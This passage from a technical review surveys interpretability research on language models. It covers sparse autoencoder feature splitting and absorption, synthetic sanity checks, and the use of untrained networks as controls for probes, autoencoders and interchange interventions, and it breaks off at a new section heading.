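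The team had picked these examples because they were easy to check, so a colleague also scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric, which had a maximum score of 14, covered how well an explanation matched the unit's activity and the tokens it made more likely. He judged examples from the whole range of activity to catch units that follow a clear pattern only when most active. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. In an automated test, Anthropic's Claude model used explanations of the units to judge which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

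The latents leave part of the layer unexplained. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the MLP's improvement in prediction. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages make the method look better than it is, since a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP can reach similar ones.

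### Deeper models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models with several layers. They compared the interpretability scores of the SAE latents with those of single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis looks for directions with unusually uneven values. The SAE latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Later features may be harder to describe from the input alone because they are often best explained by their effect on the output. Single coordinates of the residual stream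 were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect if its axes have no special status.

One latent was active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. The team also tested a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". They swapped in latent activities from a sentence with a different name and measured how close the output came to that sentence's output. Getting equally close took fewer swaps with SAE latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, so sparsity contributed to it.

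This reconstruction also lost a good deal of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Roughly, the model's uncertainty rose from that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40.

### Splitting: the list depends on its length

Bricken and colleagues found that the latents changed with the size of the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. With 512 latents, one was active on all base64 text, which is computer data written as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, three latents were active on base64 text, and with 16,384, many more were.

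The three base64 latents made sensible distinctions. One activated more on letters and another more on digits. This difference matters for prediction because the program that cuts text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit can't be another digit. The third latent seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded its examples and found ordinary readable text, a pattern nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

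Splitting can also go much further than seems natural. One of the larger dictionaries contained over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. These distinctions partly reflect the network's behaviour. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator", while a finer one for "the" in machine-learning papers promoted "dataset" and "classifier". But a network could also represent "the" and "machine learning" separately and add the two. Because the sparsity penalty favours one specific latent over two general ones, the SAE might learn a combined latent whether or not the network itself combines them into a single feature.

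Bricken and colleagues suggested that there might be an ideal list of features, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones approach. They also allowed that some features might form continuous families, in which case there would be no correct number of features. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a level of sparsity beyond which reconstruction suddenly got worse, since that might have marked the right number of active features. They found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction instead, and took it as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

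### Absorption: a latent with holes in it

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the latents at each level of detail are often unreliable, which makes splitting harder to reconcile with one true list. In an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to be active on tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its dictionary vector contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This latent was about five times as active as the general one would have been, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of that direction.

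The team confirmed this by asking the model to name the first letter of a word while they removed one latent at a time. For "short", removing the word's own latent had by far the largest effect. The effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" part out of that latent's vector. The model was therefore using the general property, but the SAE had encoded it in the latent for a specific word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

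The sparsity penalty causes it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Both have perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature has a total activity of 2 when both are present, so its average activity over all inputs is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

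The SAE can instead give the second latent the direction of the sum of the two features and switch the first latent off whenever the second is on. The sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the average becomes

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second solution has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies and two more features. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the solution with the hole.

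The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues gives little assurance here, because hierarchies violate its assumption about combinations of features. For example, no text contains the word "short" without its initial S. Such hierarchies are common in language. Every dog is an animal, for instance, and every sonnet is a poem.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so enlarging the dictionary to approach an ideal list makes the problem worse. No SAE's best latents matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. The test probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. But it covers only spelling, which may be unusually prone to absorption because every word has a first letter.

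### Recovering features that are known to exist

None of these studies could compare an SAE's output with a full list of the features in a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial activations whose features were all known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones. For each true feature, they looked for the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity to it.

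| How often features occur | SAE type | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |
| All equally often | TopK | higher than the others | 99.9% |
| Some far more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| Some far more often than others | TopK | about 71% | 43% |

Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. When all features occurred equally often, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK dictionary vector. When frequencies were unequal, which is closer to what researchers see in language models, all four SAE types recovered mainly the most common features.

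An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features because it has so many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will usually come close to a given activation, whether or not those 20 produced it. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the correct solution could be found, and that the other three types had found different ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of directions used for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

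The test was hard because the artificial space had little or no room to spare. The theoretical width for 20 active features out of 3,200, $k \log(n/k)$, is about 100 before any constant factor. Real models may be less crowded, although nobody knows how many features they have. The test was easier in another way, because the artificial features occurred independently and so lacked the hierarchies that cause absorption. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

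### Dictionaries that are barely allowed to learn

Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained dictionary from one that training had barely changed. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One restricted version kept its dictionary vectors fixed at random directions. Another let the vectors change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder's directions and trained the dictionary vectors.

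Besides explained variance and interpretability, they used two tests. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Causal editing tries to change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone. For example, it transfers latent activities from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts survive. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs:

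| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic interpretability, measured here as the share of correct answers, was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 to 0.88 for the best restricted one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that restricted SAEs match trained ones, citing restricted scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAE. But the two restricted scores come from different SAEs, and neither matched the trained one on every test. Across all the layers, models and restrictions tested, the gaps were often small, but full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing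 and 20 of 30 for editing.

The restrictions also leave the vectors considerable freedom. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the second dictionary in the table could still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors would almost never reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but a weaker match could still be useful. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

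Fixing the dictionary also leaves the encoder trainable, and the encoder alone determines when a latent is active. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on that, so a high score with a random dictionary shows that these tests don't measure the directions the latents write. It doesn't show that a latent can be interpretable without any learning. The random-encoder version is the better control for that claim, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for latents with untrained input weights.

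The editing scores also need a different baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the intended fact and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the dictionary fixed at random directions improved the score only about a quarter as much as the trained one did. In layer 19 of the same model, even the trained SAE scored just 0.51, so its near-tie with the restricted versions in that layer is little evidence about any of them.

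### Weak scores, a weak tool or nothing to find

These results could mean that the scores are poor measures, that SAEs are poor at finding features, or that language models have no such features. The artificial data show that the first two can both be true. Three types of SAE missed nearly all the features built into the data, and an explained variance of 71% did not reveal this failure.

Comparisons with simpler tools suggest that SAEs are a weak tool for real models too. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 yes/no classification tasks, using either raw activations from Gemma-2-9B or selected SAE latents. They expected the latents to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled. In most comparisons, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, then tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on new data. Including them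 brought no average improvement under any of these conditions. SAE probes that used only the last token performed best on 2.2% of the tasks. Combining latents from all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

One latent for "living room" was legible but followed the English words more than the idea. It recognised the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase itself. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this limitation.

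Kantamneni and colleagues don't think their study settles how useful SAEs are in general. Even a perfect list of features might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary probe can already combine thousands of numbers. An SAE can also uncover things nobody was looking for. One latent revealed ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. An ordinary probe also flagged such sentences, but the latent was right more often on the mislabelled examples.

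The model's own neurons are an even simpler alternative. An MLP neuron has the same form as a latent, with one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the tests designed for SAEs to neurons. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 on automatic interpretability and SAE latents scored 0.78. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. On sparse probing, neurons scored 0.83 and SAE latents 0.85. Neurons showed almost no absorption. SAEs were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, but the scores on that test were unstable.

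One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each was, and found 14 neurons and 15 latents interpretable. This is hard to reconcile with Bricken and colleagues' medians of 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. The two studies used different models and SAEs. Ye and colleagues also showed only the ten texts where a unit was most active, while the earlier study covered the whole range of activation. A neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if the judge sees just its strongest examples. That would favour neurons, but it can't explain why 35 of the 50 latents also seemed meaningless. Each study had only one judge, so the disagreement is unresolved.

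The first-letter experiments are evidence that models contain structure to find. A linear probe found the "starts with S" direction on words where the SAE's latent did not activate, and removing that direction's contribution changed the model's answer. The model was using this structure, but the SAE had divided it up badly. The effects of the Arabic latent support this too. Models may still have usable directions without having one definite list of them. Splitting, the smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and the tendency of SAEs with different seeds to learn different latents from the same activations are all consistent with this possibility. They are also consistent with a definite list that SAEs recover unreliably.

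Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing SAEs on models of board games, where researchers know more about the true features. In the Othello network, for example, researchers already know the directions for "mine" and "yours", so if an SAE missed them, the reason could not be that the network lacks them.

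## Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network has learned nothing, so if a probe or an SAE gives the same result on it as on a trained network, that result is not evidence that training produced the structure.

Neuroscience has a well-known example of why such tests matter. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis covered many places and made no allowance for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false positives, and proposes a statistical test. Researchers choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network. They then draw $B$ random networks with the same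 architecture and repeat the whole analysis on each, including fitting the probe. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, $p$ is about 0.01 if the trained network beats them all and about 0.05 if four of them do at least as well.

Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is evidence of what training added. Even equal scores don't prove that training had no effect, since the test may contain few of the cases that only a trained network handles, such as "not terrible" in a film review.

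*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a transformer's random initial weights already give it systematic preferences. Across varied random inputs, certain coordinates tend to have the largest value in a layer, and the network strongly favours some next tokens over others. After one model was trained for a pass over a dataset of web text, its outputs still correlated slightly more with those of its own untrained version than did the outputs of models that started from different weights. Each random network therefore has its own biases, which is a good reason to use many of them as controls.

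### What to randomise

There are several ways to make an untrained network, and they preserve different things.

| Change to the network | What it preserves | What a gap from the trained model reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the weights before the first training step | Architecture and token identity | Training as a whole |
| Redraw all weights, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Also the typical size of the weights | Training, apart from weight size |
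| Redraw the layers but keep the trained embeddings | Also what training taught the model about single tokens | The trained layers only |
| Keep the trained layers but give each token a new random vector every time it occurs | The trained layers, but not token identity | How much the analysis needs consistent tokens |

The size of the weights matters because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the random weights are very small, the layers add almost nothing and the last activation is nearly a copy of the token's embedding. If they are large, the layers' random output can be much larger than the embedding. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and draws the layers' weights from a normal distribution with an adjustable standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual value at the start of training is 0.02. Because untrained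 networks can differ this much, studies need to report the $\sigma$ they used.

Keeping the trained embeddings makes the control stricter but also changes what it tests. Training produced those embeddings, so anything a probe reads from them is learned structure, even if a simple table of words could store it.

Some controls change less than randomizing all of a network's weights. Researchers can randomize the weights of a single layer to see whether a result depends on that layer. They can also apply a random rotation to all the activations, which doesn't change what a linear probe can recover but destroys any pattern tied to individual coordinates.

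### Probes against a hundred random networks

As early as 2018, Conneau and colleagues ran probes on random encoders for comparison and found that the probes recovered a good deal of information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test to three properties, with 100 random networks for each.

The first task was to predict whether a film review is positive or negative, using a linear probe on the average of BERT's activations over the text. Every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Averaging probably helped the random networks. If each activation depends mainly on its own token, the average mostly reflects how often each word appears, and a probe can learn which words are common in negative reviews.

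The part-of-speech probe read one token at a time. BERT's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only there was it significantly higher than the random networks' accuracy. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the tokens alone and remains after random processing.

The third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings. A ridge regression on the embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, not far below the static word vectors' scores on the same places. The random layers lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' scores.

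That figure measures the gap in units of the spread among the random networks, which probably had similar scores because they shared the same embeddings. It can therefore be large even when the gain in $R^2$ is small. The gap is real, but the trained layers improved $R^2$ only modestly. Most of the geographic information the probe could recover from this model was already present before the first layer.

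An untrained network can also reveal a flaw in a test that other controls miss. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia models for several properties, including some that depend on comparing two numbers. On the number tasks, a probe on the untrained model already scored 0.86 to 0.89, where guessing gives about 0.5. The pairs of numbers in the test were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probe's training data. A probe could therefore learn a value for "seven" and another for "four" and subtract one from the other, without using anything the model had learned. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56, so that control did not reveal the flaw. Shuffling destroys the link between numbers and answers, which the probe needs to learn those values.

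The same problem affected a chess experiment that Shi and colleagues describe. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, a move that the rules forbid once the king has moved. Players tend to lose the right to castle as the game goes on, so the move number goes a long way towards predicting the answer.

### Why enough random features will satisfy a linear probe

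In these examples, the answer could be read fairly directly from the input. A wide untrained network can also make a property linearly readable when no weighted sum of the inputs could provide it.

Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1, and ask whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ answers this, because both the first input and the second must raise the score on their own but not together. With one more number, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, a linear probe can compute the answer exactly:

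$$a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

A random layer is unlikely to contain that exact unit, but it contains many other functions of $a$ and $b$ that bend in different places, and a probe can combine them into a good substitute. A probe can build more functions this way when the layer has more random units.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from older work on random features. Let $z(x)$ be a property of the input $x$ that varies smoothly enough, and let $f(x)$ be a list of suitable random functions of $x$. For any error $\epsilon$, however small, a long enough list will very probably have a linear readout $W$ with

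$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \le \epsilon$$

So a high probe score can come from the number of features rather than from anything the network has learned about $z$. The result doesn't specify how many features are enough, because that depends on how complicated the property is. In a simulation where two hidden numbers determined every input, a probe could read them nearly perfectly from about 100 random features. Real data are harder to read this way. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals and probed an image network, DINOv3, for the positions of all six. Using 768 features, the probe reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on an untrained one.

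Part of that gap came from the probe. The untrained network's features varied less, so the probe needed larger weights to use them, and ridge regression penalises large weights. When the researchers tuned the penalty for each network, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66. Studies that use the same penalty for both networks may therefore exaggerate what training contributed.

At these widths, random features often explain only part of a probe's success. They were also not enough in the untrained Othello network, where even a nonlinear probe misclassified about a quarter of the squares.

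### Predicting the activation from the property

An ordinary probe predicts a property from an activation. Kutluozen and colleagues also do the reverse and predict the whole activation from the properties. The score, which they call reverse predictivity, is the share of the activation's variance that the properties explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\, z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2}$$

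Here $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the weights and constants of the best linear prediction. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent coordinates with equal variance, and the first equals the property of interest. An ordinary probe scores 1, but the reverse score is only 0.001 because the property does not help predict the other 999 coordinates.

The reverse score has a ceiling that depends on how the activation's variance is distributed. A set of $r$ independent properties can explain no more variance than the $r$ highest-variance directions contain. In the example, the ceiling for one property is also 0.001, so the property explains as much variance as any single property could.

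In the simulation, the reverse score distinguished a wide untrained network from a trained one, but ordinary probes did not. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the untrained network, compared with 0.78 for a network trained to report the two hidden numbers and 0.99 for one trained with an added penalty on large weights. Ordinary probes scored a perfect 1.000 on both trained networks. Training can evidently change how much of the activation a property accounts for without changing how well a probe can read it.

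The tests on real networks all used image models, mostly vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers drew the scenes in two styles. In one style, the positions accounted for 35% of the attainable variance in the trained DINOv3 and 5% in an untrained copy. Directions fitted on one style also transferred to the other much better in the trained network. For 40 labelled attributes in photographs of faces, the share was 28% to 36% in trained networks and 7% to 11% in untrained ones.

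On two simpler sets of images, however, the trained DINOv3 had a lower raw reverse score than the untrained networks, even though probes predicted the properties more accurately from it. The untrained networks represented these images in very few dimensions, so a few properties could explain much of the variance. The reverse score therefore needs to be judged relative to its ceiling, and even then some comparisons changed sign when the researchers encoded the properties differently.

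The test would be harder to interpret for language models. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes very little to total variance, however cleanly the model represents it. If language models hold many sparse features in superposition, nearly all of those features would have a low reverse score. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underweights such features, and they leave language models to later work.

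### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual SAE scores depend on training. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with the four altered versions of each described in the table above. For each variant, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension and used 32 latents in total at a time.

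Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. To score an explanation, the same model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on them. The score was the AUC of these judgments.

For Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and all three random versions had overlapping scores across the layers. The version with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to explain. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance also did not clearly separate trained from random networks. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained model than the network from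 before training was, perhaps because the redrawn weights were similar in size to the trained ones.

This failure differs from the one Korznikov and colleagues found. They restricted what the SAE could learn but used a trained language model, whereas here the SAE was fully trained and the language model was untrained.

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, so they measured how closely each was tied to particular tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$ in the passages where the latent is most active. The token entropy is

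$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the random networks, it stayed lower and didn't increase with depth in the same way.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents anything abstract. The version with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy at every layer because its latents were active on unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had latents that were active on a wider range of tokens in deeper layers and that a language model could still explain. Entropy also can't distinguish, for example, a latent for the financial sense of "bank" from a latent for every "bank", since both score zero.

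### How random layers preserve readable latents

Text is sparse before any network processes it, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands and most topics are absent from most passages. Suppose the embedding is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of features that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes only the directions of the features, not the inputs on which they are active. An SAE that could find the features in $x$ therefore has a similar task in $Wx$.

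That argument covers only multiplication by a matrix, but a transformer also contains nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through a small random MLP. The output was easier to describe with a few latents than the input, even when the input was noise with no sparse features. Static word vectors and Pythia's embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Random layers may thus preserve the sparsity of text, add some of their own, or both. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in a full transformer.

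### Why one layer and chess gave different results

Bricken and colleagues had run the same kind of control on their one-layer transformer and reached the opposite conclusion. They shuffled the weights within each matrix, keeping their values but destroying their arrangement, and trained a new SAE. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores also differed between the trained and shuffled networks.

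Both results could be right, because the gap that Heap and colleagues found also depended on the model's size. One possible reason is that larger models' SAEs had more latents. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary. An SAE that large can give each token its own latent, which is trivially easy to explain. Pythia-70M's SAEs had 32,768 latents and the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096, both fewer than the number of tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues' overall result didn't change when they varied the number of latents for Pythia-160M from about 12,000 to 98,000.

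Board games allow a more demanding score, because researchers can check latents against the true position. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello and defined two such scores. To compute the first, coverage, they took a list of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and found the latent that best detects each one, as measured by F1 score. A latent's F1 score is high only if it is active on most of the positions where the fact is true and few where it is false. Coverage is the average of the best F1 scores for all the facts.

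Board reconstruction can combine information from several latents. Karvonen and colleagues used one set of 1,000 games to select latents for which some fact about the board was true at least 95% of the time when the latent was active. They then reconstructed the boards of 1,000 other games by assuming a fact was true whenever one of its latents was active.

| Chess network | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
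|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain the difference. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so sparse patterns in the tokens are already meaningful. In chess, a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no character in the record represents it.

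The scores also measure different things. Latents that respond to single tokens do well on automatic interpretability, while coverage measures how well latents capture facts that the researchers have specified and that depend on the whole game so far.

A board reconstruction score can reflect the move number rather than information about the board. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.52 at the chess model's first layer, where probes found little information about the board, when the score included pieces still on their starting squares. A latent that is active only in the opening moves can predict many of those pieces correctly. Excluding them makes it harder to score well from the move number alone.

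*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) did find a difference between trained and untrained networks in newer language models. It looks for readable features in the raw coordinates of activations, without training a probe or an SAE. Its average detection scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 on trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, and between 0.60 and 0.68 on untrained versions, where guessing gives 0.5. Of 175 candidate features, 11 reached the threshold of 0.75 in the untrained Mistral model, and none did in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models. A search without labels found only one candidate across the three untrained models, a group of coordinates that responded to unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

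The study used only one random network per model, so it couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance. But its result makes sense if random layers scramble the individual coordinates while preserving the features as directions. An SAE can learn the features' new directions, which a method limited to raw coordinates can't do.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Interventions should be a stronger test, because an untrained network has no working mechanism to edit. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that even an untrained network can pass this test if the method of editing is flexible enough.

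They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm can find the answer from one intermediate fact, which is whether the giver is named first or second. If the giver is named second, as here, the answer is the first name, and vice versa.

To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers run the network on two sentences. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate fact from the second sentence into the activation for the first. If Tom gives something to Ann in the second sentence, and Tom is named first, the edit should make the network answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana" for the first sentence. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of edits that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

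The researchers don't know in advance which part of the activation holds the fact, so they train a reversible function $\phi$ to separate it out. The edit converts both activations with $\phi$, swaps a fixed set of coordinates, and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. When Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as $\phi$, accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights, even though none of these models could do the task. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, and the method matched them to the algorithm too, though less accurately.

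A flexible $\phi$ can do this because it can solve the task by itself. An untrained transformer gives different sentences different activations, so $\phi$ can compute which names occur and who is giving, and store the answer in the coordinates that the edit will swap. When mapping back to activations, it can produce one that makes the remaining random layers output the desired name. Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that an unrestricted $\phi$ can match any network that solves a task to any reasonable algorithm for it, as long as the network's layers lose no information about the input and can still produce every output. Their experiments show that the match is possible even when the network doesn't solve the task.

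With a linear map, $\phi$ can only rotate the activation. Swapping coordinates after a rotation then amounts to

$$h' = h_1 + P(h_2 - h_1)$$

where $P$ projects onto one fixed set of directions. The edit can't look up the names and choose a different change for each pair. For it to work, the network itself must represent the order of the names along the same directions in every sentence, and its later layers must respond to a change along those directions by switching names. A wide random layer might make the order linearly readable, but random later layers have no reason to turn it into the right name.

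Sutter and colleagues followed Pythia-410M through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Training had therefore put the relevant information into a form that simpler maps could capture.

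Restricting the map to linear functions assumes the kind of representation that the experiment is supposed to discover. If a network stores something on a curve, a linear map may miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned a little of the task despite the restriction. Another safeguard is to test the map on names that weren't in its training sentences. When a separate experiment did this, accuracy fell sharply, so the map had learned something specific to the training names.

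This objection applies less to the Othello edits, because the researchers fitted their probes to the board state rather than to the moves the edits were meant to produce.

### Which measures separate trained from untrained networks

| Measure | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for sentiment in BERT | Not significantly |
| Linear probe for parts of speech in BERT | Only in the middle layers |
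| Linear probe for places in Pythia-160M | Yes in the last layers, by a modest amount |
| Automatic interpretability score of SAE latents | Hardly in the larger Pythia models, more clearly in very small ones |
| Token entropy of SAE latents | Yes, in how it changes with depth |
| SAE latents checked against a chess board | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Interventions with flexible nonlinear maps | No |
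| Interventions with linear maps | Yes, in a model that learns the task |
| Reverse predictivity | Usually, but so far only in image models |

The measures that fail to distinguish trained from untrained transformers can all score well with just token identity and a capable reading tool. An untrained transformer provides token identity, and the probe, SAE or nonlinear map is the reading tool. The board scores and linear interventions separate the networks better because they test for a fact, chosen in advance, that no single token contains and that the reading tool has little capacity to compute itself.

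A high interpretability score for an SAE on a large model is therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless the same SAE scores lower on an untrained copy. Findings such as the growing token entropy, the late-layer gain on places and the linear interventions are better evidence because each shows that training changed something, though the change for places was small.

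## Repeated training runs: whether the same structure returns

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that training produced a structure, but not that training would produce it again. Most of the results so far come from one trained model, interpreted with one trained tool, and both started from random values. This section begins with repeated training of the tool on the same model, because the disagreement between those runs is the baseline for any comparison of two models.

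### Retraining the autoencoder on a frozen model

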